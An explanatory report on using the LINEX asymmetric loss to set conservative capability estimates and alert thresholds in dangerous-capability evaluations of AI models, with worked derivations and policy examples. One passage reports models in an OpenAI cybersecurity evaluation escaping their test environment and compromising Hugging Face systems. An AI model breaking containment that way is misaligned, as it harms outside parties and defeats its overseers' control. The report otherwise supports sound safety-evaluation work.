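# LINEX loss and conservative thresholds for dangerous-capability evaluations

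## Capability thresholds and the two ways an evaluation can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or making a pathogen. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release and at intervals afterwards, and use the results to decide how strong their safeguards must be. A model may be more or less capable than its score suggests, and the two errors are not equally serious.

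Statisticians use loss functions to assign a penalty to each combination of a decision and the truth. One loss function, LINEX (short for "linear-exponential"), penalizes errors roughly exponentially in one direction and roughly in proportion to their size in the other. Applied to an AI model's test results, it would give an estimate of capability that leans towards caution by a calculable amount. Whether that amount is sensible depends on assumptions about harm and about the test.

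### What the tests measure

A capability can be impressive without being dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous once it materially weakens an obstacle that keeps a particular actor from causing a specified harm. A state laboratory and a lone novice start with different skills and resources, so the same model can help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

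In 2025, for example, Google wanted to know how much cheaper its Gemini 3 Pro model would make a serious cyberattack. It studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, and asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It then gave the model hard challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Nobody can directly observe how much cheaper the model would make an attack, and the two sets of challenges, each taken alone, would lead to very different estimates.

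In biology, the gap between test results and actual harm is even wider. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. Using the written test to measure danger would give a higher estimate than the laboratory result supports. However, a trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

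### From a score to a decision

The true capability, θ, is what the model can do when the relevant actor uses it with the prompting, tools and computing budget that actor could use. The measured score is the model's performance in the test. Irregular, an AI security company, describes a simple way to compute a score in its guide *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. Evaluators group the tasks by difficulty, run each several times because models perform inconsistently, and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each level.

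Repeating a test removes some of the luck but leaves other errors in place. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, a now obsolete OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding program through which a model uses tools and works in steps. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but cannot show that it has no more. Scores can also be too high. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a task was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory.

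A capability threshold, written T, is the level of true capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Google calls this a "critical capability level". Its level for cyber describes a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. To test whether a model meets that description, someone has to turn it into something observable. Gekker and colleagues consider a decision-maker who worries that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might attack it from inside. These developers can already program and don't need help scouting the target, but they may not be able to move from one machine to another inside the network. One possible threshold is therefore the ability to write code that does this and has a high probability of going unnoticed by standard security software.

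An alert threshold is a measured score at which one acts, set below T to allow for error. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), crossing it is also meant to indicate that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Crossing it then starts an investigation and a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyber capabilities. Google investigated, concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place anyway.

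METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that most of the policies describe capability thresholds and compare test results with them. The comparison can affect whether a developer releases a model. Helen King of Google DeepMind said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that if a model reached a critical level and Google lacked suitable safeguards, "then we would not be launching".

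A model's capability is only a proxy for the harm people fear. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. One risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

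Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. But they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of risk from AI are very unreliable. Companies would first define risk thresholds, then use them to help set the capability thresholds. This requires a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm and shows roughly what level of capability would make the risk too great.

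This division of labour matters when adding caution to an estimate. Test scores and T are measured in capability, while the consequences of a mistake are measured in harm, so a loss function has to relate the two. T may also already include some caution. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less on how likely it was to do so, which can put T too low. A developer that sets T low for safety and then also inflates its capability estimate may be correcting for the same concern twice.

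### The two errors and who pays for them

After seeing the results, the evaluators declare a capability d. Under the simplest rule, safeguards follow if d reaches the threshold T. An underestimate is a d below the true capability θ, and its size is θ − d. It leads to missing safeguards only when θ reaches T and d does not. If T is 60 on some scale and θ is 75, declaring 65 is a ten-point underestimate, but the safeguards still follow. Likewise, an overestimate leads to needless safeguards only when d reaches T and θ does not.

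When safeguards are missing, much of the harm falls on people who had no say. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The containment was too weak for the models' capabilities, and a large part of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which was not running the test. Misuse after release could harm many more people, such as a bank's customers or a hospital's patients.

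Needless safeguards delay the developer, reduce its sales, and keep users from doing what they would have done with the model. In late September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the delay proves unnecessary, it will have hurt Google and its would-be customers, some of whom would be cyber defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that firms setting cyber thresholds must weigh the benefits their models bring to defenders, since many of the skills are useful for both attack and defense. CSIS reports that after the intrusion, for example, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. Gekker and colleagues add that people may, over time, stop trusting an evaluation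 that is too strict and then ignore it when a real danger appears.

The usual reason for considering an underestimate worse than an overestimate is that a company can lift a needless restriction later, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a stolen copy of a model. This argument is persuasive for the most severe harms but weaker for a moderate cyber capability that defenders badly need. Google itself argues that, for models at the cyber threshold, security beyond a moderate level is probably not worth the harm to innovation. The developer also usually decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and it bears most of the burden of needless safeguards but only part of the harm from missing ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to argue after the fact that a risk is acceptable, and they favour criteria fixed in advance. The same reasoning applies to a margin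 of caution, because a developer that chooses it after seeing the score can choose one that lets the model pass.

### Weighing the errors: a small example

Suppose evaluators place capability on a scale from 0 to 100, with the threshold T at 60. For simplicity, let the model's true capability θ be 40, 50 or 75. Before testing, the evaluators consider all three values equally likely. The model then gets a middling score. The evaluators estimate that the probability of such a score is 25% if θ is 40, 15% if it is 50, and 10% if it is 75. The last figure isn't zero because a very capable model can still do poorly when testers fail to bring out its abilities.

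Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each capability by the chance of the observed score at that capability, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives 50% for a capability of 40, 30% for 50 and 20% for 75. These probabilities form the posterior, the distribution over the true capability given the evaluation data. Its mean, μ, is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 50, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread, is about 13. The mean is comfortably below the threshold, but there is a 20% chance that the model's true capability is well above it.

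The evaluators must now declare a single number d. The most familiar loss function is squared error, (θ − d)², which gives a loss of 100 for an error of ten points and 400 for an error of twenty. Since nobody knows θ, they calculate the expected loss, which is the average of the loss over all possible values of θ, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

| Declared capability d | Loss if θ = 40 (50%) | Loss if θ = 50 (30%) | Loss if θ = 75 (20%) | Expected loss |
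|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 100 | 1,225 | 275 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 625 | 175 |
| 60 | 400 | 100 | 225 | 275 |

Declaring 50, the posterior mean, costs least, and this holds for any posterior with a finite variance. A line of algebra shows why:

E[(θ − d)²] = σ² + (μ − d)²

Here E is the average over the posterior. The first term on the right is the posterior variance, which does not depend on d. The second is zero when d equals μ and grows at the same rate on either side. Declaring 40 and declaring 60 therefore have the same expected loss in the table, although only 60 would trigger safeguards. Squared error does account for the possibility that θ is 75, which raises the mean to 50, but it assigns the same loss to a 25-point underestimate as to a 25-point overestimate.

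One crude fix is to multiply the loss from every underestimate, but not overestimates, by some factor. With a factor of two, the declared capability that minimises expected loss rises from 50 to about 54, and the model is still released without the extra safeguards. With a factor of five, the same evidence gives about 61, and the safeguards become mandatory. Evaluators who consider underestimation worse therefore still need to decide how much to add to the estimate and justify that amount.

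LINEX is one candidate answer, and it has been used in other fields. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) mentions flood forecasting as a natural use, because predicting too low a water level is worse than predicting too high a one. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) applies it to property, using the same method of minimising expected loss over a posterior. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) proves, under technical conditions, that LINEX and squared error lead to the same estimate to a first approximation, and that the remaining difference shrinks quickly as data accumulate. The choice of loss function would therefore hardly matter with plentiful, trustworthy data, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have such data.

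Searches of the web and the preprint literature up to December 2026 found only statistics papers like these. They found no published safety framework that uses LINEX, and no regulator or researcher who proposes it for dangerous-capability evaluations. The case for using LINEX on AI models therefore has to combine the statistics literature with the literature on AI safety evaluations, which have so far developed separately.

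## The LINEX loss and the estimate it recommends

The economist Hal Varian introduced the LINEX loss in a 1975 study of how to value houses for property tax, where he needed a function to describe the cost of an assessor's mistakes. If an assessor values a house too low, the town loses revenue roughly in proportion to the error. If the value is too high, the owner may appeal, and the cost of disputes can grow much faster than the error. Varian therefore chose a function that is nearly linear for undervaluations and nearly exponential for overvaluations. Arnold Zellner, an econometrician at the University of Chicago, analysed it more generally in a 1986 paper on Bayesian estimation and prediction, and later work on LINEX usually builds on these two studies.

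### Two conventions for the sign

Papers define the LINEX error with different signs, so anyone using a formula from one should first check which error a positive a penalizes more heavily. Here, the error is the truth minus the estimate, θ − d, so a positive a penalizes underestimates more. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, use the same convention. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, instead subtracts the truth from the estimate, so a positive a penalizes overestimates more. *Focused Information Criteria* follows Zellner's convention but calls the parameter c.

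Other papers are easier to misread. Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, define the error as truth minus estimate but put a minus sign in front of a, which makes their convention equivalent to Zellner's. Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, reverses the usual definition of the error for most of the theory but uses the usual one in an application to company management.

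A sign error would be serious when evaluating dangerous capabilities, because the formula would lower the estimate when it should raise it, and the reduction would be largest when the evaluators are most uncertain.

### What each term does

The loss from declaring d when the true capability is θ is

L = b[exp(a(θ − d)) − a(θ − d) − 1], with a and b both positive.

Suppose a is 0.2 per point on the capability scale. If the estimate d is correct, the exponential term equals 1. Every five points (1/a) of underestimation multiply the term by e, about 2.72. If d is too high, the exponent is negative and the term shrinks towards zero.

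The middle term, −a(θ − d), accounts for most of the loss from a large overestimate. If d is 20 points too high, this term is 4, while the exponential has fallen to about 0.02. From there on, each extra point of overestimation adds about 0.2 to the loss, before multiplying by b. Without the middle term, the loss would keep falling as d rose, and evaluators could minimise it by declaring every model infinitely capable. With it, the slopes of the two terms cancel when d equals θ, where the loss reaches its minimum. Subtracting 1 makes that minimum zero.

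The parameter b scales the loss. Doubling b doubles the loss from every mistake, so, as Sousa (2023) points out in *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function*, it cannot change which estimate has the lowest expected loss. Evaluators can therefore calculate a LINEX estimate without assigning an absolute loss to any mistake, but they need to choose a, which determines the relative losses from different mistakes.

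The value of a depends on the unit in which errors are measured. Cain and Janssen fitted a LINEX loss to a real estate agent's judgments about the cost of mispricing a house and obtained an a of 0.0000212. The number is tiny because the errors were in dollars, and an error of one dollar hardly matters. If the errors were in thousands of dollars, a would be 0.0212 for the same loss. The product of a and the error determines how lopsided the loss is, and for an error of $10,000 that product is 0.212 in either unit.

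For large errors in the more heavily penalized direction, the loss is very sensitive to a. In an example from Sousa with b equal to 1, a four-unit error gives a loss of 20.33 when a is 0.8 and 49.59 when a is 1. Raising a by a quarter therefore multiplies the loss from the same error by about 2.4.

### Small errors are almost symmetric

The exponential function has the expansion

exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

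Put x = a(θ − d) and subtract x and 1, as the LINEX formula does. The first term left is x²/2, so for small x

L ≈ b a²(θ − d)²/2.

This is squared error multiplied by a constant, and the constant does not affect the best estimate. Zellner uses this expansion to show that LINEX approaches squared error as a becomes small, as do Christoffersen and Diebold. The next term, x³/6, makes the loss asymmetric because it is positive for underestimates and negative for overestimates. When x is small, this term is tiny compared with the squared term.

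The table shows how quickly the asymmetry appears with b = 1. The second column converts each row to points for a = 0.2.

| a × size of error | Error in points if a = 0.2 | Loss from an underestimate | Loss from an equal overestimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.149 | 0.107 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.718 | 0.368 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 20 | 49.6 | 3.02 | 16 |

Despite its exponential term, LINEX with an a of 0.2 penalizes a one-point underestimate only about 14% more than a one-point overestimate. This holds even if the underestimate leaves a model just below the threshold for safeguards, because LINEX depends only on the size and direction of the error.

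The crude fix considered earlier multiplies the loss from every underestimate by five, so the ratio is five whether the error is one point or thirty. Under LINEX with an a of 0.2, the ratio grows with the size of the error and reaches five only at about 12 points. Someone who chooses LINEX therefore accepts the claim that slightly underestimating a dangerous capability is about as bad as slightly overestimating it, while a large underestimate is far worse than an equally large overestimate.

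### Deriving the estimate

As with squared error, the evaluators choose the d with the lowest expected loss over the posterior. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, recommends this approach for environmental policy, partly because it accounts for improbable events with severe consequences.

The exponential in the loss splits into two factors:

exp(a(θ − d)) = exp(aθ) × exp(−ad).

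The evaluators choose d, so the second factor is a fixed number and comes outside the average. With μ as the posterior mean, the expected loss is

E[L] = b[exp(−ad) E[exp(aθ)] − a(μ − d) − 1].

Raising d makes the first term in the brackets smaller, because it reduces the expected penalty for underestimation. It makes the second term larger, because overestimates become bigger and more probable. To find the point where the two effects balance, differentiate with respect to d and set the result to zero:

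b[−a exp(−ad) E[exp(aθ)] + a] = 0.

Dividing by ab and rearranging gives

exp(ad) = E[exp(aθ)].

Taking natural logarithms and dividing by a then gives the LINEX estimate:

d* = (1/a) log E[exp(aθ)].

The second derivative of the expected loss, ba² exp(−ad) E[exp(aθ)], is always positive, so d* is the only minimum. As expected, b has disappeared.

Statisticians call E[exp(tθ)], as a function of t, the moment generating function of θ. Its first derivative at t = 0 is the mean of θ, its second is the mean of θ², and so on; these means are called moments. The LINEX estimate uses the function's value at t = a, which is convenient because textbooks list the function for many common distributions. For some distributions that value is infinite, and LINEX then gives no usable estimate. Cressie states the general condition that the expected loss must exist, and whether it does depends on both the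 loss function and the uncertainty.

In the earlier example, capabilities of 40, 50 and 75 had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With an a of 0.2, the values of exp(aθ) are about 2,981, 22,026 and 3,269,017, and their weighted average is about 661,900. The natural logarithm of that average is 13.4, and dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate of 67, compared with a posterior mean of 50. The estimate is higher because the capability of 75 contributes almost 99% of the weighted average, despite having a probability of only 20%.

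With a = 0.05, the same posterior gives an estimate of about 55. The estimate d* never falls below the posterior mean, because the average of an exponential is at least as large as the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). As a increases, the estimate moves from the mean towards the highest capability that the evaluators consider possible.

### The normal case and a running example

The formula becomes much simpler when the posterior is normal (a bell curve). A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so it cannot exactly describe a score bounded between 0 and 100. Suppose instead that evaluators place models on an open-ended ability scale, similar to a chess rating.

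The height of a normal curve at θ is proportional to exp(−(θ − μ)²/(2σ²)). Calculating E[exp(aθ)] means multiplying this by exp(aθ) and adding up over all values of θ. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, and completing the square gives

aθ − (θ − μ)²/(2σ²) = aμ + a²σ²/2 − (θ − μ − aσ²)²/(2σ²).

The last term describes another normal curve, with the same width as the first but with its centre moved up from μ to μ + aσ². With the usual constant in front, the area under any such curve is 1, so only the other two terms remain:

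E[exp(aθ)] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by a gives

d* = μ + aσ²/2.

The second term, aσ²/2, is the safety margin. Zellner credits this special case to Varian, with a minus sign because of the opposite convention.

Suppose two evaluations of a model both give a posterior mean of 50, and the evaluators use an a of 0.2. The first evaluation used many tasks, and its posterior standard deviation is 5. Its margin is 0.2 × 25/2 = 2.5, so the LINEX estimate is 52.5. The second used fewer tasks, and its standard deviation is 10. Its margin is 0.2 × 100/2 = 10, so the estimate is 60. Evaluators who used Zellner's sign convention by mistake would report 47.5 and 40, so the less precise evaluation would make the model look safer.

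The margin does not depend on the mean. If both posterior means had been 90, the estimates would have been 92.5 and 100. Christoffersen and Diebold prove more generally that when the distribution is normal and the loss depends only on the prediction error, the best prediction is the mean plus an amount determined by the loss function and the variance.

### Why the margin grows with the variance

Doubling the standard deviation in this example made the margin four times as large. Cain and Janssen contrast this with two other asymmetric losses, under which the margin is proportional to the standard deviation. The first loss is proportional to the size of the error, with a larger multiplier for errors in one direction. If the multiplier for underestimates is five times the multiplier for overestimates, the margin is 0.967 standard deviations, or 4.8 points for the first evaluation and 9.7 for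 the second. The second loss uses the squared error instead, and with the same ratio of five its margin is 0.636 standard deviations, or 3.2 and 6.4 points.

These two losses penalize underestimates and overestimates of the same size in a fixed ratio, so if every plausible error doubles, the best margin doubles too. LINEX has its own scale, 1/a, which is five points here. When the standard deviation is much smaller than that, most plausible errors fall where the loss is nearly symmetric. As it grows, more of them fall where underestimates are penalized many times as heavily as overestimates.

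Under LINEX, doubling the standard deviation therefore doubles both the size of the errors and the number of standard deviations that the evaluators should add. That number is aσ/2, which is half a standard deviation for the first evaluation and one for the second. Multiplying it by σ converts it to points, giving aσ²/2.

Because the margin depends on the square of the standard deviation, more precise measurement can reduce it substantially. If the uncertainty comes only from a limited number of independent tasks, running four times as many tasks roughly halves the standard deviation and cuts the margin to about a quarter. A developer could then reduce a ten-point margin to about 2.5 points without changing a.

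### Why the sample mean is a poor estimate under LINEX

The calculations so far depend on a posterior, and therefore on the evaluators' beliefs before testing. Zellner also obtained a result that does not depend on those beliefs. Suppose evaluators average n independent measurements of θ, each normally distributed around θ with a known standard deviation s. Under squared error, this sample mean is admissible, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well for every possible θ and better for some.

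The sample mean is inadmissible under LINEX because a shifted version of it always has lower expected loss. Zellner showed this in 1986, as Parsian (1990) recounts in *On the Admissibility of an Estimator of a Normal Mean Vector*. When underestimates are the worse error, the shifted version adds as²/(2n) to the sample mean. This is the same margin as before, since s²/n is the variance of the sample mean.

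The proof is short. The expected loss is now an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the measurements, with θ held fixed. Whatever θ is, the error of the sample mean has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s²/n. The moment generating function then gives these expected losses:

- sample mean: b[exp(a²s²/(2n)) − 1]
- sample mean plus the margin: b a²s²/(2n)

For any positive x, exp(x) − 1 is greater than x, so the expected loss is always smaller with the margin. If a is 0.2, b is 1 and s is 20, the sample mean of four measurements has a standard deviation of 10, and the expected loss is 6.39 without the margin and 2 with it. Sixteen measurements reduce the standard deviation to 5 and the losses to 0.65 and 0.5.

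*Shrinkage estimator of regression model under asymmetric loss* (Hoque, Wesolowski and Hossain, 2017) describes a 1987 result by Rojo about estimators that multiply the sample mean by a number c and then add a constant. If c is 1, so that the evaluators keep the full sample mean, only the LINEX margin gives an admissible estimator, and adding a few extra points to it increases the expected loss for every θ. Estimators with c between 0 and 1 are also admissible. They pull the sample mean towards a fixed value, much as a Bayesian estimate does when the evaluators have an informed opinion before testing.

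These theorems show only that someone who accepts the LINEX loss, and whose measurements have normal errors, should not report the plain average. They cannot show that LINEX is the right loss for dangerous capabilities, because they assume it. They also assume a known standard deviation, but this is a less serious restriction. In the note on forecasts, Zellner reports that the adjusted prediction still beats the unadjusted one when the forecaster must estimate the variance from the data.

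### When a constant margin is worse than none

A developer might prefer to add the same number of points to every result, which would be easy to explain and hard to manipulate. This would also be optimal if every evaluation left the same uncertainty. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger showed that, for normal processes with constant variance, the best prediction under an asymmetric loss is the mean plus a constant.

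Christoffersen and Diebold studied what happens when the variance changes, as it does in financial markets with calm and turbulent periods. They compared three predictions under LINEX: the mean alone, the mean plus a constant margin based on the average variance, and the mean plus a margin based on the current variance. If σ₀² is the variance for which the constant margin is right, the expected losses are:

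- no margin: b[exp(a²σ²/2) − 1]
- constant margin: b[exp(a²(σ² − σ₀²)/2) + a²σ₀²/2 − 1]
- LINEX margin: b a²σ²/2

Evaluations of AI models also vary in precision. One may include a thousand automatically graded tasks, while another may rely on a few trials that experts have to supervise. Suppose a developer always adds a margin of ten points, which is right when the standard deviation is 10 and a is 0.2. With b equal to 1, Christoffersen and Diebold's formulas give the following expected losses.

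| Standard deviation σ | No margin | Constant ten-point margin | LINEX margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6.39 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 89.0 | 13.2 | 4.50 |

In this example, the constant margin gives a higher total expected loss than no margin whenever the standard deviation is below about 6.5 points. The constant margin still makes underestimates rarer, but at these low levels of uncertainty it adds more expected loss from overestimation than it removes from underestimation. At a standard deviation of 2, for instance, the evaluators already know the capability quite precisely, and adding ten points makes an overestimate of roughly that size almost certain.

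At a standard deviation of 15, the constant margin of ten points is too small. The LINEX margin would be 22.5 points. Adding only ten makes the expected loss about three times its minimum, and adding nothing makes it about twenty times the minimum. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic underestimates may therefore tolerate a constant margin for precise evaluations, where it is only larger than necessary, and still have good reason to reject it for imprecise ones.

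Even with the best margin, the expected loss is ab times that margin, whatever the shape of the posterior, as long as d* is finite. In the table it is 0.5 for a margin of 2.5 points and 2 for a margin of ten. The safety margin therefore also indicates how much expected loss the uncertainty causes, and how much a better test could reduce it.

### A cautious evaluator should usually overestimate

An evaluator who uses LINEX will overestimate capabilities on average, and a critic might take this as a sign of incompetence. Zellner's note on forecasts responds to a similar complaint in economics. Researchers had been testing whether forecasters were rational by checking whether their errors averaged zero. A study by Victor Zarnowitz found that almost all forecasters had underestimated inflation, while most had overestimated real growth. Zellner pointed out that rational forecasters with an asymmetric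 loss would bias their forecasts on purpose. But the bias could also reflect an unusual period or irrationality, and researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from the errors alone.

If evaluators use LINEX and their posteriors are normal, Zellner's method can be used to estimate a from their record. With the sign convention used here, a is about twice the average overestimate divided by the average variance. Evaluators who overestimate by 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, behave as if a were 2 × 2.5/25 = 0.2. An auditor could in principle use this to check whether a developer had applied the caution it promised. Inflation forecasts can eventually be compared with official statistics, but an auditor of dangerous-capability estimates would usually have only later and better tests of the same model, which might still miss part of what it can do.

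## From a cautious estimate to a decision threshold

To choose between actions, such as releasing a model as it is or adding stronger safeguards first, a developer can compare the LINEX estimate d* with the capability threshold T. This comparison needs its own justification, because a good estimate does not guarantee a good choice. Cressie warns against putting the best estimate of an unknown quantity into a function and treating the result as the best decision about that function. Doing so is reliable only when the function is linear, and one of Cressie's counterexamples is the yes-or-no question of whether a quantity exceeds a limit.

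### The rule and its alert threshold

The rule is to require stronger safeguards when d* reaches T. With a normal posterior, d* equals μ + aσ²/2, so the rule applies when

μ ≥ T − aσ²/2.

The right-hand side is an alert threshold for the posterior mean. Evaluators reach the same decision whether they add the safety margin to their estimate or subtract it from T.

In the running example, a is 0.2, T is 60, and both evaluations gave a posterior mean of 50. The first evaluation has a standard deviation of 5 and a margin of 2.5 points, so its alert threshold is 57.5 and the model needs no extra safeguards. The second has a standard deviation of 10 and a margin of 10 points, so its alert threshold is 50, which the model just reaches.

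The posterior mean may differ from the measured score, though the two are close when people knew little before measuring, according to guidance from JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement. This assumes that the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. Many dangerous-capability evaluations don't meet this assumption, because they record the most dangerous thing a model managed to do, which is a lower bound on its capability.

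*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models such tests mathematically. In the simplest version, the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger. If that sensitivity is 0.1 per point, the result falls short of the true capability by ten points on average. If a model's true capability is 65, the tests detect that it has passed 60 in only 39% of cases. Without other information, a result of 50 would suggest a capability of about 60, even before adding a margin for caution.

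A model can also become more capable after the test, for example when someone builds better tools for it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for developers to apply a safety margin that accounts for such improvements. Under LINEX, evaluators could do this by letting θ stand for the capability at the next full assessment. Suppose they expect an increase of four points by then, with a standard deviation of 3, and treat it as independent of the uncertainty about current capability. For the first evaluation, the mean rises to 54 and the variance to 25 + 9 = 34. The LINEX estimate rises from 52.5 to 57.4, which is still below T.

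### Choosing between two actions

Now suppose a developer can release a model with or without extra safeguards. Releasing it without them causes harm of h exp(aθ), where h is a positive constant. Adding them costs K, whatever the model's capability, and prevents all of this harm. K and the harm must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

The developer does not know θ, so it compares K with the expected harm, h E[exp(aθ)]. By the definition of the LINEX estimate, E[exp(aθ)] equals exp(ad*). The safeguards are therefore worth their cost when

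h exp(ad*) ≥ K.

Let T be the capability at which the two options cost the same, so that h exp(aT) = K. Substituting this for K gives exp(ad*) ≥ exp(aT), which holds exactly when d* ≥ T. Comparing d* with T therefore minimises expected cost, provided harm has this exponential form. The derivation works for any posterior with a finite d*, not just a normal one.

It also means that a model known to have capability d* would cause the same expected harm as the model whose capability is uncertain. Economists call such a value a certainty equivalent.

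With a = 0.2 and T = 60, the harm without safeguards is K exp(0.2(θ − 60)). This is 0.14K at a capability of 50, K at 60 and 20K at 75. The table applies the rule to three cases with a mean of 50: the two evaluations and the earlier posterior with three possible capabilities.

| Posterior | Chance that θ is at least 60 | LINEX estimate d* | Expected harm, in multiples of K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
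| Normal, σ = 5 | 2% | 52.5 | 0.22 | No extra safeguards |
| Normal, σ = 10 | 16% | 60 | 1.0 | Safeguards (break-even) |
| 40, 50 or 75, with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% | 20% | 67 | 4.1 | Safeguards |

A developer that added extra safeguards only when θ was more likely than not to exceed T would release all three models without them. Cressie shows that this rule amounts to treating both mistakes as equally bad. A developer could instead assign a larger fixed loss to missing safeguards. If that loss were four times the loss from needless safeguards, the developer should add them once the chance of exceeding T reached 20%. But the loss from missing safeguards would then be the same at a capability of 61 as at 75, whereas under exponential harm the net loss is about 0.2K at 61 and 19K at 75.

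The two-action argument uses less of the LINEX loss than the estimate does. Under LINEX, the loss grows with every extra point of overestimation, but the loss from needless safeguards never exceeds K, even if the evaluators overestimate the capability by 40 points. The choice therefore doesn't depend on the linear term or the scale parameter b. A developer can adopt the rule without believing that LINEX describes the loss from a wrong estimate, but it has to believe that harm grows exponentially with capability at a rate a, which is a substantial empirical claim.

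Real safeguards prevent only some of the harm. If they prevent a share r of it, they are worth their cost when r h exp(ad*) ≥ K, which raises T by (1/a) log(1/r). In the example, safeguards that prevent half the harm have a threshold 3.5 points higher, because the same spending prevents less harm. The higher threshold would be a poor reason to leave a very capable model with weak safeguards, since the developer could also withhold the model, which costs more and has its own threshold.

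In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for some risks, to capture significant dangers that appear below the critical levels. A developer with several levels could compare the same d* with the threshold for each, as long as the harm grows at the same rate a throughout.

### When the threshold itself is uncertain

So far T has been exactly 60, but few developers could defend such a precise number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one threshold in the Anthropic policy it reviewed was quantitative, and that Anthropic did not explain how it would measure that threshold. Another threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and evaluators could reasonably disagree about where that falls on a numerical scale.

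Thresholds may also shift as the world changes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that developers will revise them repeatedly, partly because society's infrastructure adapts to more capable AI. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, could raise the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous.

In the two-action problem, T is uncertain if the developer does not know h, which determines how much harm follows from a given capability. Since h/K equals exp(−aT), the harm in multiples of K is exp(a(θ − T)). Safeguards are worth their cost when the average of this expression is at least 1. If the uncertainties about θ and T are independent, the average splits into two factors:

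E[exp(aθ)] × E[exp(−aT)] ≥ 1.

Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives the condition d* ≥ T*, where

T* = −(1/a) log E[exp(−aT)].

This is the cautious value of the threshold. It is never higher than the mean of T, because unexpectedly low thresholds add more expected harm than unexpectedly high ones remove. If T is normal with mean μ_T and standard deviation σ_T, then T* = μ_T − aσ_T²/2. Writing σ_θ for the standard deviation of the capability, the full rule becomes

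μ ≥ μ_T − a(σ_θ² + σ_T²)/2.

Suppose the best guess for T is still 60, but with a standard deviation of 10. Its cautious value is then 50. The first evaluation's LINEX estimate is 52.5, which is above this value, so its model now needs safeguards even though the model and its score haven't changed. The total margin is 0.2 × (25 + 100)/2 = 12.5 points, so the alert threshold is 47.5. The model would avoid the safeguards only if the standard deviation of T were below about 8.7.

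Ten of these 12.5 points come from uncertainty about T, and even a perfect capability test would not remove them. The developer could reduce the margin more by studying how capabilities lead to harm, such as how far a given cyber skill would get an attacker inside a real company, than by improving the test. Koessler and colleagues stress that AI risk estimates are unreliable, and that unreliability is a good reason to put a wide distribution around T. With a large a, the resulting margin could exceed any margin for the test itself.

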